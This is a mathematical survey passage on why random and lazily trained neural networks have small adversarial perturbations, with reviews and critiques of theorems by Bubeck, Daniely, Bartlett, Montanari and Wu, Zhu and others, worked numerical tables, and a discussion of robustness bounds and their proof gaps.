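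The ReLU theorem applies to very high-dimensional inputs. If we set every unspecified constant to 1, then at input dimension d = 3,072 the theorem requires a width m of at least about 200,000 units and at most about 80, so no width qualifies. Some width qualifies only once d reaches about 2.4 million. Bubeck and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They drew 100 random networks of each size, tried 100 random inputs on each, and searched along the gradient for a change in the output's sign. With one hidden layer, they found a sign change for every input once d and m were both above 50, and the required step size was roughly constant in d and m. The same held for networks with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed larger d and m before the search succeeded for every input. Near-linearity thus appears in networks far smaller than those the theorem covers.

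For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the same direction, Σ aᵢwᵢ, for every typical input instead of the gradient at x. About half the units are active at any typical input, so this direction has a cosine of about 1/√2 with the gradient there. A perturbation along it therefore needs to be only about 41 percent longer than one along the gradient. Researchers had already found such "universal" perturbations in trained image classifiers.

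### From shrinking layers to any width

The first theorem in this series, by Daniely and Schacham, covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth, but it requires each layer's width to be a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's as the input dimension d grows. Their attack is gradient flow, which follows the gradient continuously. It flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

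Because gradient flow can turn, Daniely and Schacham need to show only that the gradient's norm stays large, not that the gradient keeps its direction. Their proof uses the fact that when a random matrix reduces the dimension, the image of the unit ball contains a ball of some constant radius c. This remains true, with a smaller c, after deleting a fixed share of the matrix's columns. An inactive unit has the same effect as deleting one column from the next weight matrix, so the property holds as long as enough units stay active. Enough do, because a short move from x changes a layer's inputs by only a small total amount, and each unit that switches off accounts for part of that change. With L weight matrices, the gradient's norm is then at least cᴸ everywhere near x. Since the output at x is small, the flow soon brings it to zero.

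This theorem applies to any data, including data for which a robust classifier exists, unlike the theorems that attribute adversarial examples to the data distribution. Daniely and Schacham find the case where a robust classifier exists interesting because people recognize images without being fooled by adversarial examples. They conjectured that the result requires neither shrinking widths nor full connectivity.

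*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the shrinking condition. Its theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth whose narrowest layer, counting the input, is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Networks in which every width is polynomial in every other, for instance, meet this condition. In the networks the theorem covers, one gradient step of size about 1/√d relative to the input flips the sign of the network's output.

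The proof compares the gradients at x and at a nearby point y by swapping the pattern of active units one layer at a time. Each layer contributes one term, which is the product of the weights above that layer, the change in its active units, and the weights below. All the terms must be small for every y in a ball around x, so the proof again uses a grid of test points.

A grid over a ball in 3,000 dimensions has roughly e³⁰⁰⁰ points. If a later layer has only 100 units, its random weights can fail at a given point with probability about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too high to rule out a failure somewhere on the grid. But once the ball has passed through a layer of 100 units, its image has at most 100 dimensions, and a grid of about e¹⁰⁰ points covers it. Bartlett and colleagues therefore build a new grid whenever a layer is narrower than all those before it. Every layer between these bottlenecks then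 has enough units to keep its failure probability low enough for a grid of that size.

Bottlenecks also limit the size of the region around an input in which the network is nearly linear. For inputs of length √d, the region's radius is the square root of the narrowest layer's width, divided by a power of a logarithm. The attack only needs to move the input a constant distance, so a moderately narrow layer does not protect the network.

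The theorem's numbers are again far from those of practical networks. The proof assumes that the narrowest width is at least (C H ln d_max)^(240H), where H is the number of hidden layers and d_max is the largest width. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, this requires a width of at least about 10⁷⁸⁰. The bound on the perturbation also grows exponentially with depth, but this growth is an artifact of the proof, because near-linear networks have adversarial distances close to the first-order estimate, which doesn't depend on depth.

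These results left open what happens when the width is exponential in the input dimension. Bubeck and colleagues thought this case might be different in nature, at least for ReLU networks, because such a network is close to its infinite-width limit, a random function called a Gaussian process. Montanari and Wu (2022) settled the question in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* with a theorem that has no upper limit on width and also applies to Gaussian processes. The activation only has to be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

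Montanari and Wu improve the result by requiring the network to be nearly linear only along the direction of the gradient step, so they don't need a grid. That direction depends on the same weights as the network, and they handle this dependence by conditioning. The gradient at x depends on the first weight matrix W only through Wx and one further combination of its rows. Given these two vectors, the rest of W is still Gaussian and independent of the attack.

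Write gᵢ for the input to unit i before the attack. If f(x) is positive, subtracting s times the gradient from x changes this input to

(1 − μ)gᵢ − β bᵢ φ′(gᵢ) − γuᵢ.

Here bᵢ is √m times the unit's output weight, which Montanari and Wu take to be Gaussian, and uᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise. The coefficients μ, β and γ are of order s/d, s/√m and s/√d, so no unit's input changes much. The effects of the μ and γ terms average out in the output. The β term lowers every unit's contribution, and the total decrease is s times the average of φ′(Z)², exactly as the linear approximation predicts.

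The calculation gives the adversarial distance along the gradient in the limit of many inputs and units:

distance / ‖x‖ ≈ (|Z|/√d) × √(average of φ(Z)² / average of φ′(Z)²).

For a ReLU, both averages are 1/2, so the percentages in the table for the linear function also apply to two-layer ReLU networks. For the logistic sigmoid, whose output is always positive, the extra factor of about 2.6 makes the perturbation longer, but it still shrinks as 1/√d. The width m does not appear in the formula.

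Montanari and Wu also prove a version for finite sizes and activations of bounded slope. Its bound on the probability of failure includes a constant times d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4). At d = 3,072 the first term is 0.13 before multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee is weak at that size.

A second theorem by Montanari and Wu covers deep networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that all the widths grow with the input dimension, at any rates. The proof repeats the conditioning argument at each layer, showing that the attack changes the units' inputs in the same three ways and that the changed signal still points almost in its original direction. One gradient step of relative size ξ/√d then flips the sign with probability approaching 1, for any ξ that grows with d, however slowly.

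### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the input, so it has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected layer of the same size. The earlier proofs therefore do not apply to it directly.

The proof in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) does not use the gradient. Suppose the input has n positions with c channels each, so its dimension is d = cn. A fully connected network is the special case n = 1. The proof has three parts.

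The first is a rotational symmetry. Applying the same rotation to the c channel values at every position of the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. Rotating Gaussian weights doesn't change their distribution, so a random network at a fixed input behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated input.

Next, the network must be balanced, which means that reasonable shares of the rotated inputs give positive and negative outputs. If every activation is an odd function, such as tanh, then negating the input negates the output, so exactly half of the rotated inputs give each sign. (This requires c to be even, so that negating all the channels counts as a rotation.) For ReLU networks, Daniely shows that each sign very probably has a share of at least 1/ln c. The proof uses about √(ln c) random rotations of the input. If the depth is fixed, the rotated inputs are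 still a constant distance apart at the last hidden layer, so the random output weights almost certainly give some of them positive values and others negative ones.

The last part is an isoperimetric inequality, which is a statement about how quickly a set grows when we add everything near it. In a space of high-dimensional rotations, any set with a fixed share of the volume comes within a short distance of nearly every point. Almost every rotated input is therefore close to both a positive and a negative point. For odd activations, the result is an adversarial perturbation of relative length at most

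τ r/√(c − 2), with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32).

The number r depends on the input and lies between 1/√min(c, n) and 1. It is near the lower end for inputs that look random.

With odd activations, this result holds at every width and depth, because only the first layer has to be random. Its constants are explicit. For a fully connected tanh network with 3,072 inputs and no biases, it guarantees with 95 percent probability that there is an adversarial perturbation no longer than 20 percent of the input's length. This is several times the length in the linear case, but it applies to networks of real size. For convolutional networks, the bound depends on the number of input channels. A colour image has only three, so the bound exceeds the length of the image itself. The argument proves that a perturbation exists but doesn't show how to find it.

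Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, show that one gradient step of relative length about 1/√(cn) flips the sign of the output with probability at least 95 percent, as long as most input values are not close to zero. They call this distance essentially the shortest possible, because a random linear function already requires it. Ignoring constants, the distance is 0.4 percent for an input with 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels, compared with Daniely's earlier bound of 12.5 percent in the worst case and 1.6 percent for inputs that look random.

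The argument again shows that the output is bounded, the gradient is not too short, and the gradient changes little nearby. It also requires a new bound on how far a random convolution can stretch a signal. Standard results on random matrices assume independent entries, but a convolution repeats the same weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel apply a Fourier transform over the positions, which splits the convolution into separate blocks, one for each frequency or pair of opposite frequencies. There are at most as many blocks as positions, and each acts on at most 2c dimensions, so standard methods work on each block.

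Their assumptions are stricter than Daniely's. The depth must be fixed, and the activation must have a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The positions must wrap around at the edges. The number of channels in each layer must be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions, and it must not grow much from layer to layer. Image classifiers usually start with three channels and then add many more, so they do not meet the last two conditions.

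The table summarizes the conditions under which each theorem guarantees a nearby adversarial example.

| Result | Networks | Widths | Depth | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Fixed | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, smooth or ReLU | Below exponential in d; for ReLU also well above d | Two layers | One gradient step |
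| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | Fixed | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | Any, if all grow with d | Fixed | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, odd activation | Any | Any | None given |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Channels well above the logarithm of input size | Fixed | None given |
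| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth | Channels must not grow much between layers | Fixed | One gradient step |

### What changes in very deep networks

Every theorem in the table about ReLU networks requires a fixed depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that some limit on depth is necessary. They consider random ReLU networks with at least d³ hidden layers, all of the same very large width. With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between the outputs at any two inputs of length 1 is at most about √(ln d/d). When d is large, the output therefore has the same sign everywhere, so no perturbation can change the label, but the network is useless as a classifier.

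The cause is that each random ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike. If two inputs to a wide layer form an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between its outputs is

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ,

which is larger than cos θ. For small angles, each layer reduces θ by about θ²/(3π), so after H layers the angle is roughly 3π/H. The table follows two inputs that start at right angles. The last column is θ/π, the chance that random output weights give them opposite signs.

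| Hidden layers | Angle between the two signals | Chance of opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 1 | 71° | 40% |
| 10 | 29° | 16% |
| 100 | 5° | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.5° | 0.3% |

For d = 3,072, the theorem requires about 29 billion layers and an even larger width. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between fixed depth and depth d³. The earlier result shows that the slope of a network with H hidden layers varies over distances of about 1/H of the input's length, and the attack needs the slope to stay steady over about 1/√d of that length. These distances are equal when H is about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10, so one-step attacks on random ReLU networks may begin to fail at around that depth. This is a rough estimate, and no theorem confirms it.

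Adversarial examples disappear at great depth only if the network's output is unbalanced. Montanari and Wu note that if a network gives each sign to a fixed share of inputs spread evenly over a sphere, isoperimetry guarantees adversarial examples at any depth. Daniely's theorem for odd activations is one case of this. A very deep balanced network still has adversarial examples, but its function may be too rough for a single gradient step to find them. Depth therefore gives random networks no useful kind of robustness. It can make the attacker's search harder or remove the distinctions between inputs that a classifier needs.

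### From random to trained weights

These theorems describe untrained networks, although Daniely's result allows freedom in the later layers. Their proofs rely on the weights being independent of the input. Training breaks this independence. It can turn the gradient towards directions that matter for the task and increase |f(x)| at the training examples, and either change could move the decision boundary further away. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear and vulnerable for the same reason. Later work gives a partial answer for lazily trained networks.

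In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They scaled each image of 784 pixels to length 28. At this scale, the theory for random weights predicts adversarial distances of about 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units, roughly a tenth of the image's length. The trained networks were less fragile than the theory predicts for random ones, but by a modest factor. The experiment does not show whether this fragility came from the random initialization or from training.

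## Bounds on average robustness under lazy training

The sensitivity of a lazily trained network is at most its sensitivity at random initialization plus the change due to training, and three groups have bounded this sum. The two earlier bounds grow with the square root of the width. The third, from Zhu and colleagues' "Robustness in Deep Learning: The Good (Width), the Bad (Depth), and the Ugly (Initialization)", rises with width at first and then falls to a constant.

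### The formula and a worked example

The theorem covers bias-free, fully connected ReLU networks with L weight matrices, m units per hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs, trained with squared loss on inputs of length 1. It bounds perturbation stability for random perturbations of size up to ε, where a larger value means a less robust network. Let β₁, β and β_L be the standard deviations of the starting weights in the first, hidden and last layers, and let γ = β√(m/2), which is 1 under He initialization. Up to a constant factor,

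perturbation stability / ε ≤ [ β₁ β_L m √(L³) e^(−m/L³) + β₁ β_L √(m o) ] × γ^(L−2).

The part with the exponential, which we can call the training term, is meant to cover the change in the input gradient during training. The other part, the starting term, is the sensitivity of the random network. Inserting the three sets of variances and dropping constants gives these bounds:

| Scheme | Bound on perturbation stability / ε |
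|---|---|
| He | √(L³m/d) e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
| LeCun | the He bound × 2^(−(L−2)/2) |
| Allen-Zhu | √(L³m/o) e^(−m/L³) + 1 |

Apart from the dropped constants, the bounds differ by the same factors as the three schemes' initial outputs, so the rows differ only because of the scale of the output.

The example below gives the bound for the MNIST handwritten digits (d = 784 pixels, o = 10 classes) and a network with L = 5 under He initialization, with all hidden constants set to 1.

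| Width m | Training term | Starting term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 62 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The width m enters the training term as √m e^(−m/L³), which peaks at m = L³/2. Zhu and colleagues call widths below the peak under-parameterized and widths above it over-parameterized, terms that compare the number of weights with the number of training examples. But the formula does not include the number of examples, and its peak depends only on depth. The next table compares the peak with the width at which a network has as many weights as MNIST has training images (60,000).

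| Depth L | Width at the peak, L³/2 | Width at which weights equal training images | Bound at the peak (He) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 76 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 32 | 65 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 108 | 58 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 54 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 500 | 50 | 15 |

Near depth 5, the width at which the bound peaks happens to match the width at the boundary between under- and over-parameterized networks. The bound peaks at about 3,000 weights for depth 2 and about 2.4 million for depth 10. Doubling the training set would move that boundary but not the peak.

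### Where the two terms come from

The proof splits the trained network's input gradient into the gradient at initialization and the change during training. The triangle inequality lets the proof bound each part separately.

The starting term follows from the same layer-by-layer recursion that gives the size of a random network's input gradient, run forwards from a perturbation δ. The mean squared change in the output is

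½ m o β₁² β_L² γ^(2(L−2)) ‖δ‖².

The average length of the change is at most the square root of this mean. Under He initialization, this bound is √(2o/d) times ε, or 0.16 ε in the MNIST example, at every width and depth. This part of the proof is sound, and it gives the constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The training term relies on lemmas by Allen-Zhu and colleagues about how far the gradients of a wide network can change when its weights move slightly. Let ω be the most that training changes any weight matrix, measured by how far the change can stretch a vector of length 1. Let s be a cap on the number of units per layer that switch on or off. Up to constants, the input gradient then changes by at most

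√(L³ s ln m + ω² L³ m) × β₁ β_L √m γ^(L−2),

except with a probability of about e^(−s ln m). Raising the cap s weakens the bound but makes failure less likely. Zhu and colleagues set s ln m to m/L³ + ω², so the probability of failure is e^(−m/L³ − ω²). The factor e^(−m/L³) in the theorem therefore starts out as the probability that a bound fails. It does not measure how little the gradient moves. To turn it into an average, they integrate the probability that the change exceeds δ over all δ from zero to infinity.

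### A gap in the proof

The integration step does not work for small δ. With the chosen cap, the bound on the gradient's change is never below about √(m/d) under He initialization, even when ω = 0. For δ below this level, the lemmas give no information, so the calculation has to allow a probability of 1 that the change exceeds δ. Zhu and colleagues instead extend their formula to this range, where it corresponds to a negative ω². At δ = 0, the extended formula would mean that training leaves the gradient exactly unchanged with probability at least about 1 − e^(−m/L³).

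Setting the probability to 1 in that range adds about √(m/d) to the bound, so the training term grows with the square root of the width. In the MNIST example at width 1,000, this raises it from 0.004 to about 1.1.

In a bias-free ReLU network, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, which also explains why the gradient's change cannot vanish as the width grows. If x has length 1, changing the output at x by some amount requires changing the gradient there by at least as much. Under He initialization with d = 784, a single output starts at about 0.05 in size, so training it to reach a label of 1 changes the gradient at that input by at least about 0.95, however wide the network is.

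The lemmas also require the cap s to lie within a certain range, which is empty unless the width m is at least of order oL³. The peak at L³/2 is probably below this limit. If so, the lemmas do not apply to the rising part of the curve. The formula omits the number of training examples, but its conditions depend on it, because the width that Allen-Zhu and colleagues require grows with that number.

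The claim that sensitivity levels off in very wide networks can be justified without this proof. In the lazy limit, the trained network is the random initial function plus a kernel correction, and neither depends on the width. Perturbation stability should therefore approach a constant. However, that constant depends on the training inputs and labels, which do not appear in the theorem.

### The earlier bounds, which grow with width

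Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, bounded the input gradient of the loss for a fully connected ReLU network with H hidden layers. They assumed that the first and last layers stay fixed and that no other weight matrix moves further than R/√m from its start, where R is a constant. The bound holds for any weights in this region, so it covers adversarial training as well as standard training. At every point within a distance ε of a given input, the gradient's length is, with high probability, at most of order

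√(m H).

The loss can rise by at most ε times the largest gradient in the ball. Wu and colleagues concluded that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations and used the result to explain a pattern in their experiments with adversarial training.

Their proof has the same two parts as the later one, and both come from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Moving the weights and the input slightly changes the gradient by at most about (R/√m + ε)^(1/3) H² √(m ln m), and the initial gradient is at most about √(mH). The lemma requires R/√m + ε to be no larger than c/(H⁶ ln³m) for a small constant c, which makes the change smaller than the bound on the initial gradient. With c and R both set to 1, a network with five hidden layers would need about 10¹⁸ units in each to meet this condition, and the perturbation would have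 to be shorter than a billionth of the input's length.

The factor √m comes from a loose bound on the gradient at initialization. Gao and colleagues give the output weights variance 1 and all other weights variance 2/m. By the gradient recursion, the mean squared length of the input gradient is then 2d at every width, and the output also stays of order 1.

We get a bound of √(mH) by multiplying the length of the output weight vector, about √m, by the most that the remaining layers can stretch any vector. This bound is tight only if the output weights point in the direction those layers stretch most. Random output weights are spread over m directions, and only about d of these affect the gradient with respect to the input. So the bound's growth with width is not evidence that the random network becomes more sensitive.

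Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the average Lipschitz constant of a network with independent Gaussian weights. If layer j has h_j units and weights of standard deviation σ_j, their bound is the product over all layers of

(√h_(j−1) + √h_j) × σ_j.

Each factor bounds the average maximum amount by which one random matrix can stretch a vector, so this bound is a form of the simple product bound and grows exponentially with depth in the same way.

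How the bound changes with width depends on how σ is scaled. With σ fixed, every hidden layer contributes a factor that grows as √m. Under He initialization, σ shrinks as 1/√m, so each layer between two hidden layers contributes 2√2 ≈ 2.8 at any width. Only the first layer's factor, √2 (1 + √(m/d)), still grows with width. For the MNIST example with five layers, the bound is 93 at width 16, 81 at width 62 and 106 at width 1,000. At all three widths, the gradient of a single output at a typical input has a length of about 1.4.

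Their bound for convolutional networks is even looser, because it replaces the number of units with the full size of the feature map. A layer with 64 channels, a 32 × 32 map, 3 × 3 filters and He weights contributes a factor of about 29 to the bound. Splitting the convolution by frequency, as in the recent proof for random convolutional networks, gives a maximum stretch of about 3 for the same layer.

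Huang and colleagues also suggest that weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, improves robustness by reducing σ, which lowers the bound. But shrinking all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network by the same factor doesn't change any of its decisions. If weight decay makes such a network more robust, it must do so by changing the relative sizes or directions of the weights.

Zhu and colleagues compared the three bounds under Allen-Zhu initialization. The table gives the form of each bound for one output and its value for five layers, with constants set to 1. The last row also uses d = 784.

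| Quantity | Form | Width 1,000 | Width 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' bound | √(L³m) e^(−m/L³) + 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Wu and colleagues' bound | √(mL) | 71 | 2,200 |
| Huang and colleagues' bound | 2^((3L−5)/2) √m | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Gradient length in the random network | √d | 28 | 28 |

Part of the improvement comes from the choice of measure. The two older bounds limit the slope in the steepest direction, whereas the constant 1 in the newer bound is the response to a random direction, which is smaller by a factor of √d. In the steepest direction, the constant would be 28. Compared with 28, Wu and colleagues' bound is only 2.5 times too high at width 1,000 but about 80 times too high at width 1,000,000.

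### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 50 epochs without adversarial examples. The networks had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers and eleven widths, in powers of two from 16 to 16,384. Under He initialization, perturbation stability rose and then fell as width increased, at all five depths. It increased with depth under He initialization and decreased with depth under LeCun initialization. The theorem predicts the direction of all three trends.

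Convolutional networks with 4 to 10 layers behaved similarly, with larger differences between depths. In two residual networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, perturbation stability also increased with depth but rose and fell only slightly with width. Allen-Zhu initialization gave much the same curves as He initialization except at depth 2.

The theory and experiments agree less well in the details. At depth 2 the formula peaks at width 4, below every width tested, so it predicts that the curve falls throughout the tested range, but the measured curve rises first. The experiments used cross-entropy, while the theorem assumes squared loss. Zhu and colleagues verified lazy training only in two-layer networks, so it is unclear whether the theory applies to the deep, narrow networks where much of the rise occurs.

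Some of the rise may already be present before training. In deep, narrow random networks, variation between weight draws lowers the average gradient length by a factor of about e^(−β/8), where β = 5H/m for H hidden layers of width m. At width 16, this factor is about 0.96 for a 2-layer network and 0.70 for a 10-layer network, and it approaches 1 as width grows. Perturbation stability at initialization should therefore increase slightly with width and then level off. This effect cannot explain the later fall, or why the measure increased with depth under He initialization, so those trends must come from training.

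One possible cause is the size of the outputs. Minimizing cross-entropy favors large outputs, and a network that fits the data faster can reach larger ones in the same number of epochs. Its perturbation stability then increases even if its decision boundaries do not move. The published curves plot perturbation stability without dividing it by output size or by the gap between the top two classes, so they cannot rule this out.

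### Why average sensitivity says little about an attacker

Zhu and colleagues prefer an average measure of robustness to the Lipschitz constant, which reflects only the worst case. They compare this average with probabilistic robustness, a notion from other researchers that lies between the average and the worst case. They also prefer it to counting misclassified adversarial examples, because that count mixes robustness with how well the network has learned the task. Their average uses the first-order change at the clean input, which does not include the classifier's accuracy.

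These are good reasons to average over inputs, but perturbation stability also averages over perturbations, which is a separate choice. One can instead take the worst perturbation at each input and average over inputs only, as Huang and colleagues do with their "empirical Lipschitz constant". For each test image, they use PGD to look for the perturbation that changes the output most relative to the perturbation's size, then average the ratios. To first order, the equivalent for Euclidean perturbations is the average length of the input gradient.

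The difference is again a factor of about √d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves the matching result for lengths. To change the decision of a linear classifier with a constant term, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, or 28 times as long on MNIST. An attacker who can search only a random k-dimensional subspace needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as long as the smallest one. On MNIST, the factor falls from 28 to about 5 when k = 30, so being able to search even a small subspace removes most of the protection.

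The factor changes the shape of the theorem's curve as well as its height, because only the starting term assumes a random direction. The proof bounds the training term by the full length of the gradient's change, so that term already covers the worst direction. If an attacker chooses the direction, the starting term in the MNIST example could be as large as √o = 3.2 instead of 0.11. With the training term as the theorem states it, the bound becomes 4.6 at width 16, 5.1 at width 62 and 3.2 at width 1,000, so it falls from its peak by a factor of 1.6 instead of 17.

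The term "perturbation stability" can be confusing because papers define it differently. Wu and colleagues introduced it to mean the share of inputs whose predicted class stays the same under every permitted perturbation, and Huang and colleagues use it the same way. Under this definition, a higher value means a more robust network. The share depends on both the slope and the distance to the decision boundary, whereas Zhu and colleagues' measure depends only on the slope.

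### What the bound implies about depth

The next table gives the theorem's bound for the MNIST example at several depths, again with constants set to 1.

| Depth L | He, width 1,000 | He, width 100,000 | LeCun, width 1,000 | LeCun, width 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.0071 |
| 20 | 89 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.00023 |

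Under He initialization, depth worsens the bound only through the training term. At width 1,000, going from 5 layers to 20 raises the bound from 0.12 to 89. At width 100,000, the same change has almost no effect. The √(L³) growth appears only when the width is not much larger than L³, and the lemmas behind the training term do not apply at those widths. The theorem therefore does not imply that depth hurts a sufficiently wide network with He initialization. In the random network, before training, the average response is at most 0.16 ε at any depth.

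LeCun initialization gives the opposite trend because the network's output shrinks with depth. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal fades, and they describe a trade-off between robustness and ease of training. However, shrinking the output does not change adversarial distances at the start of training, so it provides no gain in robustness at that point. The bound also does not always fall with depth. At width 1,000, it drops, rises twentyfold between 5 and 10 layers, and then drops again.

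The exponential improvement with depth also disappears once training fits the labels. Suppose a network with one output has learned to give +1 or −1 on inputs of length 1. Since f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, its gradient at each of those inputs has length at least 1, and a random perturbation of size ε changes the output by at least about 0.8 ε/√d on average. With 20 layers and a very large width, the theorem's bound under LeCun initialization is 0.002 ε/√d, which is 400 times smaller than this minimum. No choice of the hidden constant can remove the conflict, because the bound keeps shrinking with depth while the minimum stays fixed. Fitting the labels increases the size of the output, and the gradient has to grow with it. The exponential improvement therefore applies to a random network, or to one that training has barely changed.

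## Whether lazily trained networks keep the weakness of their random start

Under squared loss, a lazily trained network is its random starting function f₀ plus a kernel correction, so its input gradient also has two parts. With coefficients c = M⁻¹(y − f₀(X)), the gradient is

∇f(x) = ∇f₀(x) + Σ cᵢ ∇K(x, xᵢ).

The correction depends on the start as well as the labels, because it has to cancel the starting outputs at the training inputs. Regrouping the terms of f separates the two influences:

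f(x) = [f₀(x) − k(x)·M⁻¹f₀(X)] + k(x)·M⁻¹y.

The bracket is the part of the start that survives training. It is zero at every training input, but its gradient there usually isn't. The last term is the kernel's fit to the labels alone. In the infinite-width limit, f₀ averages to zero over random starts and K is fixed, so the mean squared gradient of f is the sum of the two parts' mean squared gradients. On average, a random start can therefore only make the network steeper, by an amount that depends on how much of ∇f₀ training cancels.

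### A linear example

For a linear function f(x) = w·x, we can work out both parts exactly. Suppose d = 784, the starting weights have variance 1, and the n training inputs are random vectors of length about 1 with random labels of ±1. Gradient descent moves w only within the span of the training inputs, so it leaves unchanged the component of the starting weights perpendicular to that span, which has squared length about d − n. The labels determine the component inside the span, which has squared length about nd/(d − n − 1). At a training input, the output is ±1 and the adversarial distance is 1/‖w‖.

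| Training examples n | Gradient from the start | Gradient from the labels | Adversarial distance, random start | Adversarial distance, zero start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8 | 3.2 | 3.6% | 31% |
| 100 | 26.2 | 10.7 | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| 400 | 19.6 | 28.6 | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 700 | 9.2 | 81 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With few training examples, nearly all the fragility comes from the random initialization, but with many it comes from fitting the labels exactly, which is hard when the labels are random. A wide nonlinear network's weights can move in far more than d directions, so it can take many more examples to cancel the effect of its initialization.

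### One gradient step still works after lazy training

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) extended the one-step attack on random two-layer ReLU networks to lazily trained ones. Their network is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ φ(wₛ·x), with inputs of length 1, fixed random signs aₛ and starting weights of variance 1. They call training lazy if every hidden unit's weight vector stays within C₀/√m of its start, for some constant C₀.

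For any fixed input, with high probability over the random start, moving the input one gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the sign of the output. This holds simultaneously for every network within the permitted distance of the start, whatever the training algorithm. So for any data on the unit sphere, all these networks very probably have a robust error of at least 90 percent at a perturbation size of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Even adversarial training cannot avoid this if it stays within that distance. This seems to conflict with proofs that adversarial training converges in wide networks.

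The proof tracks three quantities.

1. **The output stays bounded.** Moving one unit's weights by C₀/√m changes the output by at most C₀/m, so all m units together change it by at most C₀.
2. **The gradient stays long.** It starts with a length of about √(d/2). The weight changes themselves alter it by at most C₀. Training can also switch units on or off, but only units whose starting input lies within C₀/√m of zero, which is at most about C₀√m of them. Their effect on the gradient is about √(C₀d)/m^(1/4), which is small compared with √d in a wide network.
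3. **The network stays nearly linear.** The same count of switching units shows that training barely disturbs the local linearity already proved for the random network.

C₀ would have to be of order √d for training to cancel the random gradient, but the theorem keeps C₀ fixed as d grows. The theorem therefore applies when the network can fit its data without its weights moving that far. Multiplying all the hidden weights by the same positive number does not change any of the network's decisions, so the result also covers networks that leave the lazy regime only because their hidden weights all grow by the same factor.

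The width must be at least of order d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24). With all constants set to 1, a network for MNIST images would need a width of at least 8.8 million and at most about 140. The two conditions become compatible only when d reaches about 3 million.

The experiments show similar behaviour at ordinary sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks with m = 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images resized to d = 25 to 784 pixels. They stopped training if any unit's weights moved further than C₀/√m from their starting values, with C₀ between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1 percent. The gradient's length grew roughly as √d, and the smallest one-step perturbation that flipped the label shrank roughly as 1/√d. A larger C₀ made the gradient longer but also increased the perturbation needed to flip the label.

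They also ran adversarial training with PGD, moving the weights back to the permitted region after each update. With 1,000 units and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d. At 784 pixels, this threshold is 18 percent of the input's length, about seven times the median adversarial distance for a random linear function. So a distance that shrinks as 1/√d can still be fairly large at a given d.

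A second test used a fixed perturbation of 0.2 and 784-pixel inputs, and varied the width m and how far each unit could move. Networks became completely robust to PGD once their units could move slightly further than 25/√m. The corresponding C₀ of 25 is close to √784 = 28, as we would expect if robustness requires cancelling the random gradient, but a test at one input size cannot confirm that C₀ grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

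At width 1,000, a movement of 25/√m is only 3 percent of a weight vector's starting length. It can still switch up to 57 percent of the units, because a unit's starting input is typically about 1, while its weight vector has length 28. Small relative weight changes therefore do not guarantee that a network of this width stays close to its linear approximation.

### What happens with unlimited data

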